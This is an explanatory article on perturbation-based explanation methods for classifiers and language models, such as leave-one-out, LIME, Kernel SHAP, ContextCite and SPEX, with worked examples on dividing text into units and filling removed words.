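# Explaining predictions by removing words, hiding image segments and moving table values between intervals

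## How switching parts of an input on and off yields an explanation

A machine-learning classifier takes an input, such as a product review, a photograph or a patient's record, and returns a score for each possible label. A large neural network or a big ensemble of decision trees computes these scores using so many learned numbers that a person can learn very little by reading them. One family of explanation methods uses only the model's inputs and scores. An analyst changes a recognisable part of the input, runs the model again and records how far the score moves. If removing a part moves the score a lot, the part counts as important for that prediction. In text the parts are words or pieces of words, in images they are patches of adjoining pixels, and in tables they are ranges of values, such as an age between 30 and 40.

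Explanations of this kind are post-hoc, local and model-agnostic. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (Sokol and Flach, 2020) gives working definitions of these terms. A post-hoc explanation comes from something other than the predicting model, whereas a linear regression's own feature weights explain its predictions. A local explanation covers a single prediction and may not hold for others. A model-agnostic method works with any family of model, and the methods here do so by using only inputs and outputs.

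The best-known method of the family is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). In one of its first demonstrations, described in *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained a classifier to separate newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It reached 94% accuracy on held-out posts. LIME's explanation of one post put much of the weight on "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words that have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. The explanation revealed that the classifier had learned a quirk of the collection, which could not be seen from its accuracy.

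### The shared procedure

The methods differ in their arithmetic but follow the same steps. Here $f$ is the trained model, and $x$ is the input whose prediction the methods explain.

1. Divide $x$ into $d$ units, each of which will be on or off as a whole. A sentence yields tokens and an image yields segments. In a table, each column yields one unit: the fact that the explained row's value lies in a certain interval.
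2. Draw on/off vectors $z$, strings of $d$ ones and zeros in which 1 means that a unit is present and 0 that it is absent. The explained input is the vector of all ones.
3. Turn each vector into an input $h(z)$ that the model can read.
4. Query the model and record $f(h(z))$.
5. Compute from the recorded pairs an influence score for each unit.

Pihlgren and Främling (2024), in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, name the same five stages for images: segmenting, sampling, perturbing, predicting and attributing. An interpretable representation describes an input as a list of units that are each present or absent. Sokol and Flach (2024), in *Interpretable representations in explainable AI*, examine this representation separately from the calculations that follow it.

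Most of the difficulty is in the third step. Many text classifiers accept shorter sentences, so the analyst can delete a word, though some analysts replace it with a mask token. An image network needs a value for every pixel, so the analyst has to cover the segment, usually with a solid colour. A model for tables usually needs a value in every column, so switching a unit off means moving the value into a different interval. The fill is whatever replaces an absent unit, and the units together with the rule $h$ make up the perturbation domain. For text and images, $h$ normally gives the same input each time for the same vector, but for tables it involves a random draw, so one vector can represent many different rows.

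### One unit at a time

The simplest influence score switches off a single unit and takes the difference:

$$s_i = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i})$$

Here $x_{\setminus i}$ is the input with only unit $i$ off. The formula gives the leave-one-out score, which is positive when the unit raised the prediction. The score is on the same scale as the prediction, so if the prediction is a probability, a score of 0.2 means that the unit raised it by twenty percentage points. The whole explanation takes $d + 1$ queries. Harbecke (2021), in *Explaining Natural Language Processing Classifiers with Occlusion and Language Modeling*, calls the approach a true black-box method because it needs neither the model's internal values nor knowledge of its structure.

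Leave-one-out can miss the importance of redundant parts of an input. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, give the example of "1 OR 1", which equals 1. If either value is hidden, the other still guarantees a result of 1, so leave-one-out gives both values a score of zero, as if neither had contributed. Such redundancy is common in text. For example, a review containing both "wonderful" and "superb" may keep the same predicted score when either word is removed.

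Their remedy is to look at every subset of the values. When neither value is known, the expected answer to the OR question is 3/4, since three of the four possible pairs give 1. When either value is known, the expected answer is 1. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff, averages the change each value makes when it becomes known, over all the orders in which the values could become known. The first value raises the expected answer by 1/4 if it becomes known first and by nothing if it becomes known second, so its share is 1/8. The second value also gets 1/8, and the two shares add up to the total increase of 1/4.

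### Fitting a linear surrogate

LIME also looks beyond single removals, by way of regression. It fits a simple model, the surrogate, to the answers that the explained model gives on many perturbed inputs, and the surrogate's parameters serve as the explanation. In general form LIME solves

$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g \in G} \; \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

where $G$ is a class of simple models, $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly $g$ imitates $f$ near $x$, and $\Omega$ penalises complexity. In the usual version $g$ is linear in the on/off vector, and the loss is a weighted sum of squared errors:

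$$g(z) = w_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{d} w_i z_i, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(h(z)) - g(z)\bigr)^2$$

The coefficient $w_i$ is the influence score of unit $i$. (Ribeiro and colleagues write the linear model without the intercept $w_0$, which Pihlgren and Främling include.) The weights fall with distance from the explained input:

$$\pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x, h(z))^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

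Ribeiro and colleagues use cosine distance for text and Euclidean distance for images. The analyst sets the width $\sigma$. A large $\sigma$ gives all samples nearly equal weight, while a small one gives substantial weight only to inputs with very few units missing. The penalty $\Omega$ forbids more than $K$ non-zero coefficients. Since an exact search over all sets of $K$ units would take too long, LIME first picks $K$ units with the lasso, a regression that shrinks weak coefficients to zero, and then fits their coefficients by least squares.

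Kernel SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, keeps the linear surrogate but replaces the distance weight with $(d-1)\,/\,\bigl[\binom{d}{|z|}\,|z|\,(d-|z|)\bigr]$, where $|z|$ is the number of units present. This gives the most weight to vectors with nearly all units on or nearly all off. The weight is infinite for the all-ones and all-zeros vectors, so the surrogate must match the model exactly on those two. With these weights, the surrogate's coefficients are the Shapley values.

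### A worked example: "not bad"

In this invented example, a sentiment model gives the phrase "not bad" a score of 0.7, where 1 is wholly positive. The model also accepts each word alone and an empty text. Two units allow only four vectors, few enough to list. The model's scores are shown next to the values from two linear surrogates, one fitted with equal weights and one with weights that fall with distance.

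| On/off vector (not, bad) | Text | Model | Surrogate, equal weights | Surrogate, distance weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | "not bad" | 0.7 | 0.525 | 0.667 |
| 1, 0 | "not" | 0.4 | 0.575 | 0.467 |
| 0, 1 | "bad" | 0.1 | 0.275 | 0.167 |
| 0, 0 | (empty) | 0.5 | 0.325 | −0.033 |

Leave-one-out uses the first three rows. Without "not", the score drops from 0.7 to 0.1, so "not" gets 0.6. Without "bad", it drops to 0.4, so "bad" gets 0.3, and the explanation shows "bad" as raising the score.

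The equally weighted fit uses all four rows and returns 0.25 for "not" and −0.05 for "bad". The sign for "bad" changes because the word's effect depends on whether "not" is present. Next to "not", it raises the score by 0.3 (from 0.4 to 0.7). On its own, it lowers the score by 0.4 (from 0.5 to 0.1). Leave-one-out measures only the first effect, while the regression averages the two: (0.3 − 0.4)/2 = −0.05. For "not", the effects are 0.6 and −0.1, which average to 0.25. Both methods describe the same model correctly, but leave-one-out gives the effect of deleting "bad" from this phrase, while the regression gives the word's average effect across the phrase and its fragments.

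The surrogate also fits badly, missing each of the four scores by 0.175. It adds up separate word effects, so it has no term for how "not" changes the effect of "bad". More samples would not help, because the four already cover every combination of the words being switched on and off.

Now let $D$ be the number of missing words, and choose $\sigma$ so that one missing word halves the weight. The weights become 1 for the full phrase, 1/2 for each single word and 1/16 for the empty text. The coefficients become 0.5 for "not" and 0.2 for "bad", so "bad" is positive again. As $\sigma$ shrinks further, they approach the leave-one-out scores of 0.6 and 0.3. So a setting that few readers of an explanation see determines whether "bad" appears as praise or as criticism.

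The Shapley values here are 0.25 and −0.05, which match the equal-weight scores only because there are just two units. The intercept differs because Kernel SHAP fixes it at 0.5, the score of the empty text, so that the intercept and the Shapley values add up to the score being explained (0.5 + 0.25 − 0.05 = 0.7). On larger models, the choice of weights also affects the scores. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) reports that the Shapley weights and LIME's exponential weights divide non-linear effects among the features in significantly different ways.

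### Too many vectors to try

With $d$ units there are $2^d$ on/off vectors. Ten units give 1,024, twenty give more than a million, and an image cut into 49 segments gives about $5.6 \times 10^{14}$. Beyond a dozen or two units nobody tries them all, so every method except leave-one-out has to work from a sample, and how it draws that sample can affect the explanation.

LIME randomly chooses how many units to keep and then which ones, so its samples include both sparse and nearly complete inputs. Pihlgren and Främling's random sampling instead keeps each segment independently with probability one half. With 49 segments, about three quarters of these samples keep between 21 and 28, and pictures close to the original almost never occur. The software package *shapr* (2025) draws vectors in proportion to the Shapley weights. It always includes the all-ones and all-zeros vectors and replaces their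 infinite weight with a large constant such as a million.

Pihlgren and Främling offer some evidence on how many samples are enough for images. They explained the predictions of three image networks on 1,000 photographs, each divided into about 49 segments. To score an explanation, they covered each photograph step by step, once starting from the least influential pixels and once from the most influential, and subtracted the average prediction of the second run from that of the first, so a higher score is better. Leave-one-out, which needed at most 50 queries, scored 13.3%. A LIME-style regression on 50 random samples scored only 6.8%, as expected when there are about as many coefficients to estimate as data points. It reached 24.1% with 400 samples and 25.8% with 4,000 to 8,000. Most of the improvement came by 400 samples, but that figure is for these networks and this number of segments,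 and may not apply to a long document.

Each sample requires a model call. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues took under three seconds on a laptop to explain a random forest's prediction using 5,000 samples, and about ten minutes to explain one prediction of an image network.

### Where the procedure came from

Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko described the leave-one-out idea in 2008 as a general way to explain a classifier's individual predictions. They compared the model's prediction with its average prediction when one feature's value varied. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) applied the idea to images by sliding a grey square across a photograph and recording the probability of the correct class at each position. They wanted to find out whether the network was locating the object or relying on its surroundings. For a picture of a Pomeranian with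 a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the network predicted "tennis ball" if the ball was still visible.

LIME added the surrogate and the explicit on/off vector in 2016. The 2017 paper on SHAP, the framework that includes Kernel SHAP, showed that LIME and five other methods all produce explanations of the same additive form, and that within that form only the Shapley values satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) widened the family to 26 methods and described each by three choices: how it removes a feature, which model behaviour it examines, and how it summarises a feature's influence. On their account, LIME for images and Zeiler and Fergus's method, which they call occlusion, both examine the model's prediction. LIME replaces removed features with default values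 and summarises influence by fitting an additive model, while occlusion replaces them with zeros and summarises influence by removing one part at a time.

Sokol and Flach treat the choice of removal as the weak point, whereas that description presents it as one of several settings that can be freely combined. They complain that explainers are still built with the representations used in the first methods, with little thought about whether these suit the problem, and that the assumptions behind these defaults affect the scores.

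### Fact and foil

Sokol and Flach call the 1 in an on/off vector the fact and the 0 the foil. These terms are useful because it is easy to forget that an influence score always compares a unit's presence with one particular form of its absence.

The leave-one-out score of "bad" in "not bad" depends on the foil, even when the model, the phrase and the formula stay the same. With deletion as the foil, and still using invented numbers, the score is 0.3. If the analyst instead replaces "bad" with "good", and the model gives "not good" 0.2, the leave-one-out score is 0.5. If the replacement is "terrible", and the model gives "not terrible" 0.6, it is 0.1.

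*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes three common ways to define a feature's absence. The first replaces the feature with a fixed reference value. The second averages the model's outputs over many values drawn from a reference distribution, regardless of the features that stay. The third averages only over values that occur together with the features that stay. The second and third agree only when the features are independent, which they seldom are in real data. For example, if "pregnant: yes" stays in a patient record and sex is switched off, drawing sex from the whole population will make about half the test records pregnant men. The model may return anything for these records because they are off-distribution, meaning unlike those it was trained on. The third method avoids such inputs, but it requires estimating which values occur together, which is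 a hard statistical problem.

Covert and colleagues argue for the third answer on the ground that only it is consistent with the axioms of probability. This is a good argument when the goal is to measure how much information a feature carries. It is weaker for an engineer who wants to know how the model reacts when a camera lens is partly covered, because the blank patch then represents the missing input being studied. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions and that a study should report its own alongside the scores, which seems reasonable given the example with two words and three foils.

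### Measures of quality

Nobody has a list of the true influence scores of a real model, so researchers judge explanations by indirect measures, each with weaknesses of its own. The deletion score is the average prediction as units disappear from the input in order of influence, the most influential first, and a good explanation makes it low. The insertion score is the average prediction as units return to an empty input in the same order, and a good explanation makes it high. (Pihlgren and Främling's difference is in effect the second minus the first.)

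Agreement between repeated runs is how similar the scores, or their rankings, are when the same method explains the same prediction again with new random samples. Leave-one-out with a fixed fill always agrees with itself because it uses no random samples. LIME's scores can vary between runs, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns against overlooking the uncertainty introduced when LIME fits its surrogate.

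Surrogate fit, or R², is the share of the variation in the model's answers on the perturbed inputs that the surrogate reproduces, where 1 is a perfect match. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest estimating the surrogate's faithfulness on the samples and showing it to the user. For the equally weighted fit to "not bad", R² is about 0.35, so the explanation misses roughly two thirds of the variation in the model's answers.

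## Dividing text into units that can be removed

The analyst has to decide what counts as one unit of text, from a fragment of a word to a whole document, and this choice alone can change the sign of a score.

### From a sentence to a vector and back

An invented review reads "Good actors, but not a good film." Pre-processing may put the text in lower case, drop the punctuation and reduce words to their stems, which turns "actors" into "actor". Tokenisation then splits the result into "good", "actor", "but", "not", "a", "good" and "film". If each distinct word is one unit, the review has six units, because "good" occurs twice, and the vector for the full review is (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1).

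This list of words is not enough to reconstruct the text. "A good film, but not good actors" yields the same six units, with "good" again occurring twice, although it praises what the first review criticises. The list omits the word order, the comma, the capital letter and the plural. The software therefore has to keep the original string and record where each unit occurs. To switch off "not", it deletes the word from the stored string and returns "Good actors, but a good film." As Sokol and Flach note, the mapping is then deterministic in both directions, provided that the analyst fixes the pre-processing and the tokenisation.

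When the original string is kept, pre-processing affects only which words share a unit and which never become units, not what the model reads. Sokol and Flach suggest discarding punctuation and stop words (very common words such as "the") before tokenisation. This shortens the explanation, but a discarded word stays in every perturbed text, so it can't receive a score. Some stop-word lists include "not", which would be a serious loss in this review.

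By default, the LIME package splits text at every run of characters that are not letters, digits or underscores. "Wasn't" becomes two units, "wasn" and "t", so LIME can remove either one and keep the other.

### Every occurrence or one position

The first "good" helps the review, but the second, which follows "not", may hurt it. Suppose a sentiment model gives the full review 0.40. It gives 0.25 without the first "good", 0.50 without the second and 0.38 without either. If each occurrence is a separate unit, the leave-one-out scores are 0.15 for the first and −0.10 for the second. If all occurrences of a word form one unit, the score for "good" is 0.02, and the word appears almost irrelevant.

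Repetition can also be a reason to treat each distinct word, rather than each position, as one unit. If a review contains "superb" twice and one copy is enough to keep the prediction high, removing either copy alone changes nothing, so both positions score zero. This is the same redundancy problem as in "1 OR 1". Removing both copies together shows what the word contributes, but grouping identical words doesn't solve the problem for synonyms.

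By default, LIME treats each distinct word as one unit. The setting that controls this is `bow`, for "bag of words", a representation that ignores word order. With `bow=True`, the package removes all occurrences of a word together, and with `bow=False` it treats each position separately. The documentation recommends `bow=False` only if the classifier uses word order or the units are single characters. The default suited the word-counting classifiers common when LIME appeared. Neural language models do use word order, so according to that advice the default is usually wrong for them.

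The `bow` option also determines whether a removed word is replaced. With `bow=True` the word disappears from the text, whereas with `bow=False` the package puts the string "UNKWORDZ" in its place. A user who compares the two settings therefore changes both the unit and the fill, and cannot attribute a difference in the scores to either one. DIANNA's *Source code for lime_text*, a wrapper around the same explainer, sets `bow=False` by default. Two people who explain the same review with default settings may therefore have measured different things if one used LIME directly and the other used DIANNA.

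The documentation of ELI5, another package that fits surrogates to text classifiers, describes the same choice of whether to use word position in the surrogate's inputs. A surrogate that uses position can approximate a model that reacts to a word only at the start of a document, but its scores can be noisier and it may need more samples. By default, ELI5 instead adds pairs of adjacent words to the single words, which can give similar results in practice, according to the documentation.

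### From word fragments to passages

The main options differ in what a single switch removes:

| Unit | What switching it off removes | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct word | Every occurrence of the word | Opposite effects cancel out |
| Word at one position | One occurrence | Repeated words mask each other |
| Subword token | A piece of a word, such as a final "s" | Many pieces mean nothing alone, and they differ between models |
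| n-gram | n adjacent words | Overlapping n-grams cannot be switched separately |
| Phrase | A grammatical group of words | The result depends on a parser |
| Sentence | One sentence | The words that mattered remain unknown |
| Passage | A paragraph or retrieved document | The score may cover hundreds of words |

Language models read text as subword tokens, which are convenient units because the model's own software produces them. The text masker in the SHAP package hides whatever pieces the supplied tokenizer returns. But subword tokens make it hard to compare models. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, give the example of "Elements", which Llama-2-7B reads as "Element" and "s" and Qwen3-8B reads as one token. They use whole words so that a score for one model has a counterpart in another.

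An n-gram keeps together words that act together, and Sokol and Flach recommend adding n-grams to a plain list of words. But overlapping n-grams cannot be removed independently. In "not bad film", the pairs "not bad" and "bad film" share a word, so deleting one pair also removes part of the other. The analyst has to cut the text into pieces that do not overlap, or use the pairs as inputs to the surrogate and keep deleting single words. Longer n-grams also recur less often, as Harbecke notes in discussing how to represent text, so a five-word sequence scored in one review will seldom appear in the next.

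If "not bad" is merged into one unit, its score is the model's output for the phrase minus its output for an empty text, or 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2. These are the only two possible inputs, and a linear surrogate with intercept 0.5 and coefficient 0.2 matches the model exactly on both. Merging also avoids the question of whether "bad" counts as praise. For a reader who wants to know whether the phrase helped the review, 0.2 is a better answer than any pair of word scores.

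What the merged score leaves out is how the 0.2 came about. Qin and colleagues use a formula that gives every set of words $S$ its own effect:

$$I_S = \sum_{S' \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|S'|}\, v(x_{S'})$$

Here $v(x_{S'})$ is the model's output when only the words in $S'$ are present. For "not bad", the effect is −0.1 for "not" alone and −0.4 for "bad" alone, and the joint effect is 0.7 − 0.4 − 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.7. The positive joint effect outweighs the two negative ones, giving a total of 0.2. A model that added 0 for "fairly" and 0.2 for "good" would give "fairly good" the same merged score, so checking whether a model handles negation requires the separate effects.

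### What LIME's text coefficients converge to

LIME's scores for text come from random deletions. In *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, Mardaoui and Garreau (2020) work out what these scores would be with unlimited samples under the package's default settings, except for the step that selects a few words for display. They assume that the model's output is bounded and that the model takes a normalised TF-IDF vector as input. TF-IDF gives each word a value that rises with its count in the document and falls with the number of documents in the collection that contain it.

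For a document with $d$ distinct words, the number $s$ of words that LIME deletes is equally likely to be anything from 1 to $d$. The sample's weight depends only on the fraction of words deleted:

$$\pi = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\bigl(1-\sqrt{1-s/d}\,\bigr)^2}{2\nu^2}\right)$$

The default bandwidth $\nu$ is 0.25 (25 in the code, which multiplies distances by 100). With this value, a text that has lost half its distinct words has a weight of about 0.5, whether it lost 10 of 20 or 500 of 1,000. So for a long document, LIME's "local" explanation relies heavily on texts that few people would recognise as versions of the original.

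Mardaoui and Garreau prove that the coefficients approach a fixed vector $\beta$ as the number of samples $n$ grows. When the bandwidth is large, the value for word $j$ is approximately, up to a constant factor and terms that shrink with document length,

$$\beta_j \approx \mathbb{E}[f \mid w_j \text{ present}] - \frac{1}{d}\sum_{k \neq j}\mathbb{E}[f \mid w_k \text{ present}]$$

A word scores high if the model's average output is higher when that word is kept than when a typical other word is kept. The limiting explanation is also linear in the model, which means that the explanation of the sum of two models is the sum of their explanations. We can therefore understand LIME's explanation of a random forest by understanding its explanations of the individual trees.

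One of Mardaoui and Garreau's test models returns 1 if a review contains "food", or if it contains both "about" and "everything". When all three words are present, leave-one-out gives each of them zero, because removing any one word still leaves one of the two conditions true. LIME does better. For a wide bandwidth and a long document, Mardaoui and Garreau's formulas give roughly 0.7 for "food", 0.2 each for "about" and "everything", and close to zero for every other word. In 100 runs with default settings on a Yelp review with 35 distinct words, the scores matched the theory, and the words the model relied on stood out clearly.

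For a linear model, they find that the coefficient of a word is about $1.36\,\lambda_j\,\phi_j$, where $\lambda_j$ is the word's weight in the model and $\phi_j$ is its TF-IDF value in the document. The derivation uses approximations and an infinite bandwidth, but the results of 100 runs at the default bandwidth again agreed well. The TF-IDF value is

$$\phi_j = \frac{m_j v_j}{\sqrt{\sum_k m_k^2 v_k^2}}$$

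where $m_j$ counts the word's occurrences in the document and $v_j$ measures its rarity in the collection. This has consequences for word frequency and for document length. If a word occurs twice instead of once, its score nearly doubles, as long as it is a small part of the document. A word found in every document has $v_j = 1$, while one found in about 1% of them has $v_j \approx 5.6$. Two words with equal weight in the model can thus differ more than fivefold in their scores. As for length, if all $d$ words had the same count and rarity, each would have $\phi_j = 1/\sqrt{d}$, so a review with 100 distinct words would give each word half the score it gets in a review with 25. LIME is right to report this, since each word really does contribute less to the longer review's prediction. But it means that a reader cannot compare the size of scores between a short text and a long one.

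The weak part of the analysis is the number of samples. The guarantee requires, leaving out numerical constants,

$$n \gtrsim \max\left\{M^2 d^9 e^{10/\nu^2},\; M d^5 e^{5/\nu^2}\right\}\frac{\log(8d/\eta)}{\epsilon^2}$$

where $M$ bounds the model's output, $\epsilon$ is the tolerated error and $\eta$ is the probability of exceeding it. With the default bandwidth, $e^{10/\nu^2}$ is $e^{160}$, or about $10^{69}$. LIME uses 5,000 samples by default. The experiments suggest that the bound is far too pessimistic for reviews of about 30 distinct words, but the theorem offers no practical assurance for a long document.

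The theory also doesn't determine how to choose the bandwidth. Mardaoui and Garreau plotted LIME's coefficient for the word "came" in one document and found it negative at bandwidths near $\nu = 0.1$ and positive above 0.2. They know of no principled way to choose between such values. Their precise results also cover only linear models and simple trees, so experiments are still needed to find out whether LIME gives meaningful word scores for a neural network.

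### Prompts and generated answers

All the methods so far need a number to track, but a language model that answers a question from a set of articles returns sentences. The usual solution is to keep the original answer fixed and measure its probability as parts of the prompt are removed. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) uses the probability of the whole response, or of one chosen statement given the text before it. It converts this probability $p$ to its logit, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, because a linear surrogate can predict values below 0 or above 1, which no probability can have.

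The probability of a long answer is tiny even when the model is confident. Fifty tokens with a probability of 0.9 each have a joint probability of 0.5%. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, therefore average the log-probability over the tokens. They call any such conversion from text to a number a scalarizer. When a commercial model returns only text, the analyst has it answer each perturbed prompt and measures how similar each new answer is to the original answer, for instance with BERTScore, which compares texts using a language model's internal representations.

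These numbers measure different things. A fixed answer can lose probability because the model now prefers a paraphrase, a change that would barely affect a similarity measure. Qin and colleagues score the log-odds of the correct answer token, so their effects measure support for the correct answer even when the model answers wrongly. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that the choice of scalarizer changed the ranking of the units, and how much it changed depended on the task and model. They recommend log-probabilities where these are available. Yet in their survey of 88 machine-learning practitioners, significantly more participants judged the BERTScore explanations to be more faithful. The survey measured impressions, so it is weak evidence about which explanations were actually more faithful.

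The other difficulty is the length of the input. For an article of 98 sentences with 25 words each, leave-one-out would need 2,451 model calls over words but only 99 over sentences. After the sentence pass, the analyst can test the 75 words in the three most influential sentences, for a total of 174 calls. MExGen, the framework of Monteiro Paes and colleagues, follows this coarse-to-fine plan. It uses a grammatical parser to split text into sentences, phrases and words, and lets the user choose which units to refine.

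MExGen also restricts the sampling. C-LIME, its version of LIME, sets the number of samples to a fixed multiple of the number of units, such as ten times that number, and removes only a few units at once. Its version of the Shapley value varies only the neighbours of the unit it is scoring. To compare methods, Monteiro Paes and colleagues removed the top-ranked tokens, up to 20% of the text, and measured the area under the curve of the resulting change, where higher is better. For summaries of BBC-style news items by DistilBart, a small summarisation model, C-LIME scored 14.7 and PartitionSHAP, the SHAP package's standard method for text, scored 10.7. For question answering with Flan-T5-Large, the scores were much closer, at 61.2 for C-LIME, 59.9 for plain leave-one-out and 59.4 for PartitionSHAP. PartitionSHAP forms its own clusters of tokens, so its differences from C-LIME reflect the choice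 of units as well as how the scores are calculated.

The survey's participants showed no significant preference between explanations by sentence and explanations that went down to phrases. Coarse-to-fine refinement can also miss important phrases. A sentence that contains one strongly positive and one strongly negative phrase may score near zero as a whole, and so not be divided further. The risk is greater if only one sentence is divided. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) applied MExGen this way to three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, with a second round that covered only the words of the top-ranked sentence.

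ContextCite also removes whole sentences, but it needs fewer model calls because it assumes that few sentences matter. It keeps or drops each sentence with equal probability, records the logit of the original response, and fits a linear surrogate with the lasso, which sets most coefficients to zero. In one example, 32 samples were enough for a context of 98 sentences, although ordinary regression cannot determine 98 coefficients from 32 data points. The lasso worked because two sentences accounted for nearly all of the change in that answer, and removing both had about the same effect as the sum of the effects of removing each one alone.

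Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on up to 1,000 examples from each of two question datasets and one dataset of news articles to summarise, using Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. With 32 samples, ContextCite matched or beat the alternatives, including leave-one-out, the model's attention weights, and the similarity between each sentence and the answer. One measure was how far the log-probability of the answer fell when the one, three or five top-ranked sentences were removed. By definition, no method can beat leave-one-out when only one sentence is removed, so ContextCite's advantage there is that it needs less computation. In a more practical test, they planted instructions in the context to hijack the answer, and ContextCite ranked the planted text first more than 95% of the time. This is an easy case for a sparse method, since one sentence controls the output. An answer that draws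 a little on each of forty sentences would be much harder to explain with 32 samples.

### Scoring combinations of units

Using whole sentences or phrases as units avoids the "not bad" problem by keeping the words together. The alternative is to keep small units and search for the combinations that matter. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses the example "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score single words give positive scores to both "never" and "fails", although the praise comes from the pair. Earlier methods for scoring combinations become impractical at around 20 units, as *ProxySPEX* (2025) also notes, because the number of combinations grows so quickly. A text of 1,000 words has 499,500 pairs, without counting larger combinations.

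SPEX writes the model's output as a sum over sets of units,

$$f(m) = \sum_{k} (-1)^{\langle m, k\rangle} F(k)$$

where $m$ is the on/off vector, $k$ marks the units in a set, and $\langle m,k\rangle$ counts how many of them are on. For "not bad", the coefficient of the pair is (0.7 − 0.4 − 0.1 + 0.5)/4 = 0.175. This is exactly the amount by which the equally weighted linear surrogate missed each of the four scores. SPEX assumes that only a few coefficients are large. It chooses its masks according to an error-correcting code, the kind of code that lets a receiver repair a garbled message, and decodes the model's answers to find which sets are responsible.

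Kang and colleagues report that on long inputs, SPEX reconstructs the model's outputs up to 20% better than methods that score each unit separately. But with their settings it needs about $3{,}840 \times \log n$ calls to the model, or some 38,000 for 1,000 units if the logarithm is to base 2. They measured reconstruction on random masks, which hide about 500 words out of 1,000, so the result shows that SPEX predicts how a model reacts to heavily masked text, but not whether it predicts how the model reacts to small changes in the original.

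The measured effect of a combination of units may also depend on words that are not treated as units. Qin and colleagues took multiple-choice questions, used the words of the question and the options as units, and never removed the surrounding template. In one question about which animal does not lay eggs, changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS" in the template switched the model's choice from the correct option to a wrong one. The joint effect of "lay" and "eggs" barely changed, from 0.62 to 0.61, but that of "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06. Even when the model's answer stayed the same, most of the strong effects changed sign, more than doubled or fell by more than half.

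## What takes the place of a removed word

Sokol and Flach treat text as the easy case because an analyst can delete a word without replacing it. A classifier can indeed score "The food was bad" just as it scores "The food was not bad", but the difference between the two scores may reflect more than the influence of "not".

Deletion also moves every later word. Most text classifiers today are transformers, neural networks that record each token's position and use a step called attention to compute its representation from the other tokens. Deleting "food" from "The food was not bad" moves "not" from fourth place to third and leaves an ungrammatical sentence, "The was not bad". *An Attention Matrix for Every Decision* (Mylonas, Mollas and Tsoumakas, 2022) reports a sentence in which the attention weight between "metric" and "amazing" rose from 0.07 to 0.12 when "is" was deleted, because the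 two words became neighbours. When a placeholder replaced "is", the weight was 0.08. The example shows how deleting a word can change the way a model processes the others, though one weight in one sentence is not evidence about predictions.

### Six ways to switch off one word

Suppose a sentiment model gives "The food was not bad" a score of 0.7. An analyst who wants to switch off "not" has at least six options:

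| Method | What the model receives | Access needed | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | "The food was bad" | Text in, scores out | The effect of leaving the word out |
| Mask token | A "blank" symbol in fourth place | The model's own mask symbol, if it has one | The effect of hiding which word stands there |
| Unknown-word token | A symbol for a word outside the vocabulary | The model's own unknown-word symbol | The effect of making the word unrecognisable |
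| Blocked attention | The full sentence, with "not" cut off from the other tokens | Control over the attention step | What the other tokens yield without the word |
| Zero embedding | Zeros in place of the numbers that represent "not" | The model's internal layers | The effect of erasing the word's learned meaning |
| Sampled replacement | Several sentences, such as "The food was really bad" | Text in, scores out, and a second language model | The effect of this word compared with others likely to stand there |

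Only deletion and sampling work with any model that takes plain text. The mask and unknown-word tokens are entries in a model's vocabulary, and typing their names into a web form does not normally produce them. A subword tokenizer usually splits LIME's placeholder, "UNKWORDZ", into fragments, so the model receives a strange word rather than a gap.

Blocking attention leaves the sentence and its positions intact. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) defines it as setting the attention weights for the chosen token to zero, so that the network no longer passes the token on. During training, blocked tokens are normally padding at the end of a text, not words in the middle of a sentence. Liu and colleagues use deletion, blocked attention and a mask token in their tests and average the results. Averaging keeps one odd method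 from determining the outcome, but it also hides any disagreement among the three.

A removed word can also be replaced by a zero embedding. An embedding is the list of numbers a model uses to represent a token, and setting them all to zero should leave the token without content. Berman, Merritt and colleagues (2026) found in *What You Read is What You Classify* that it may not. They studied a classifier that sorts DNA sequences into groups of organisms, and multiplied each embedding by a number between 0 and 1, chosen by a second network to hide whatever the classifier did not need. When they masked an entire sequence, the classifier should have given every group about the same probability. It did not, because it averages the outputs at all positions and the masked positions still contributed. They had to apply the mask again just before the averaging. Text classifiers that average this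 way could have the same problem.

With partial masking, the DNA classifier's accuracy on the four broadest groups was 98.4%, close to the 99.05% it reached on unmasked sequences. When Berman and colleagues rounded the fractional mask values to 0 or 1, accuracy fell to 76.4%. Tokens with low values had apparently still been informing the classifier, so a low value in such an explanation does not necessarily mean that the model can do without the token.

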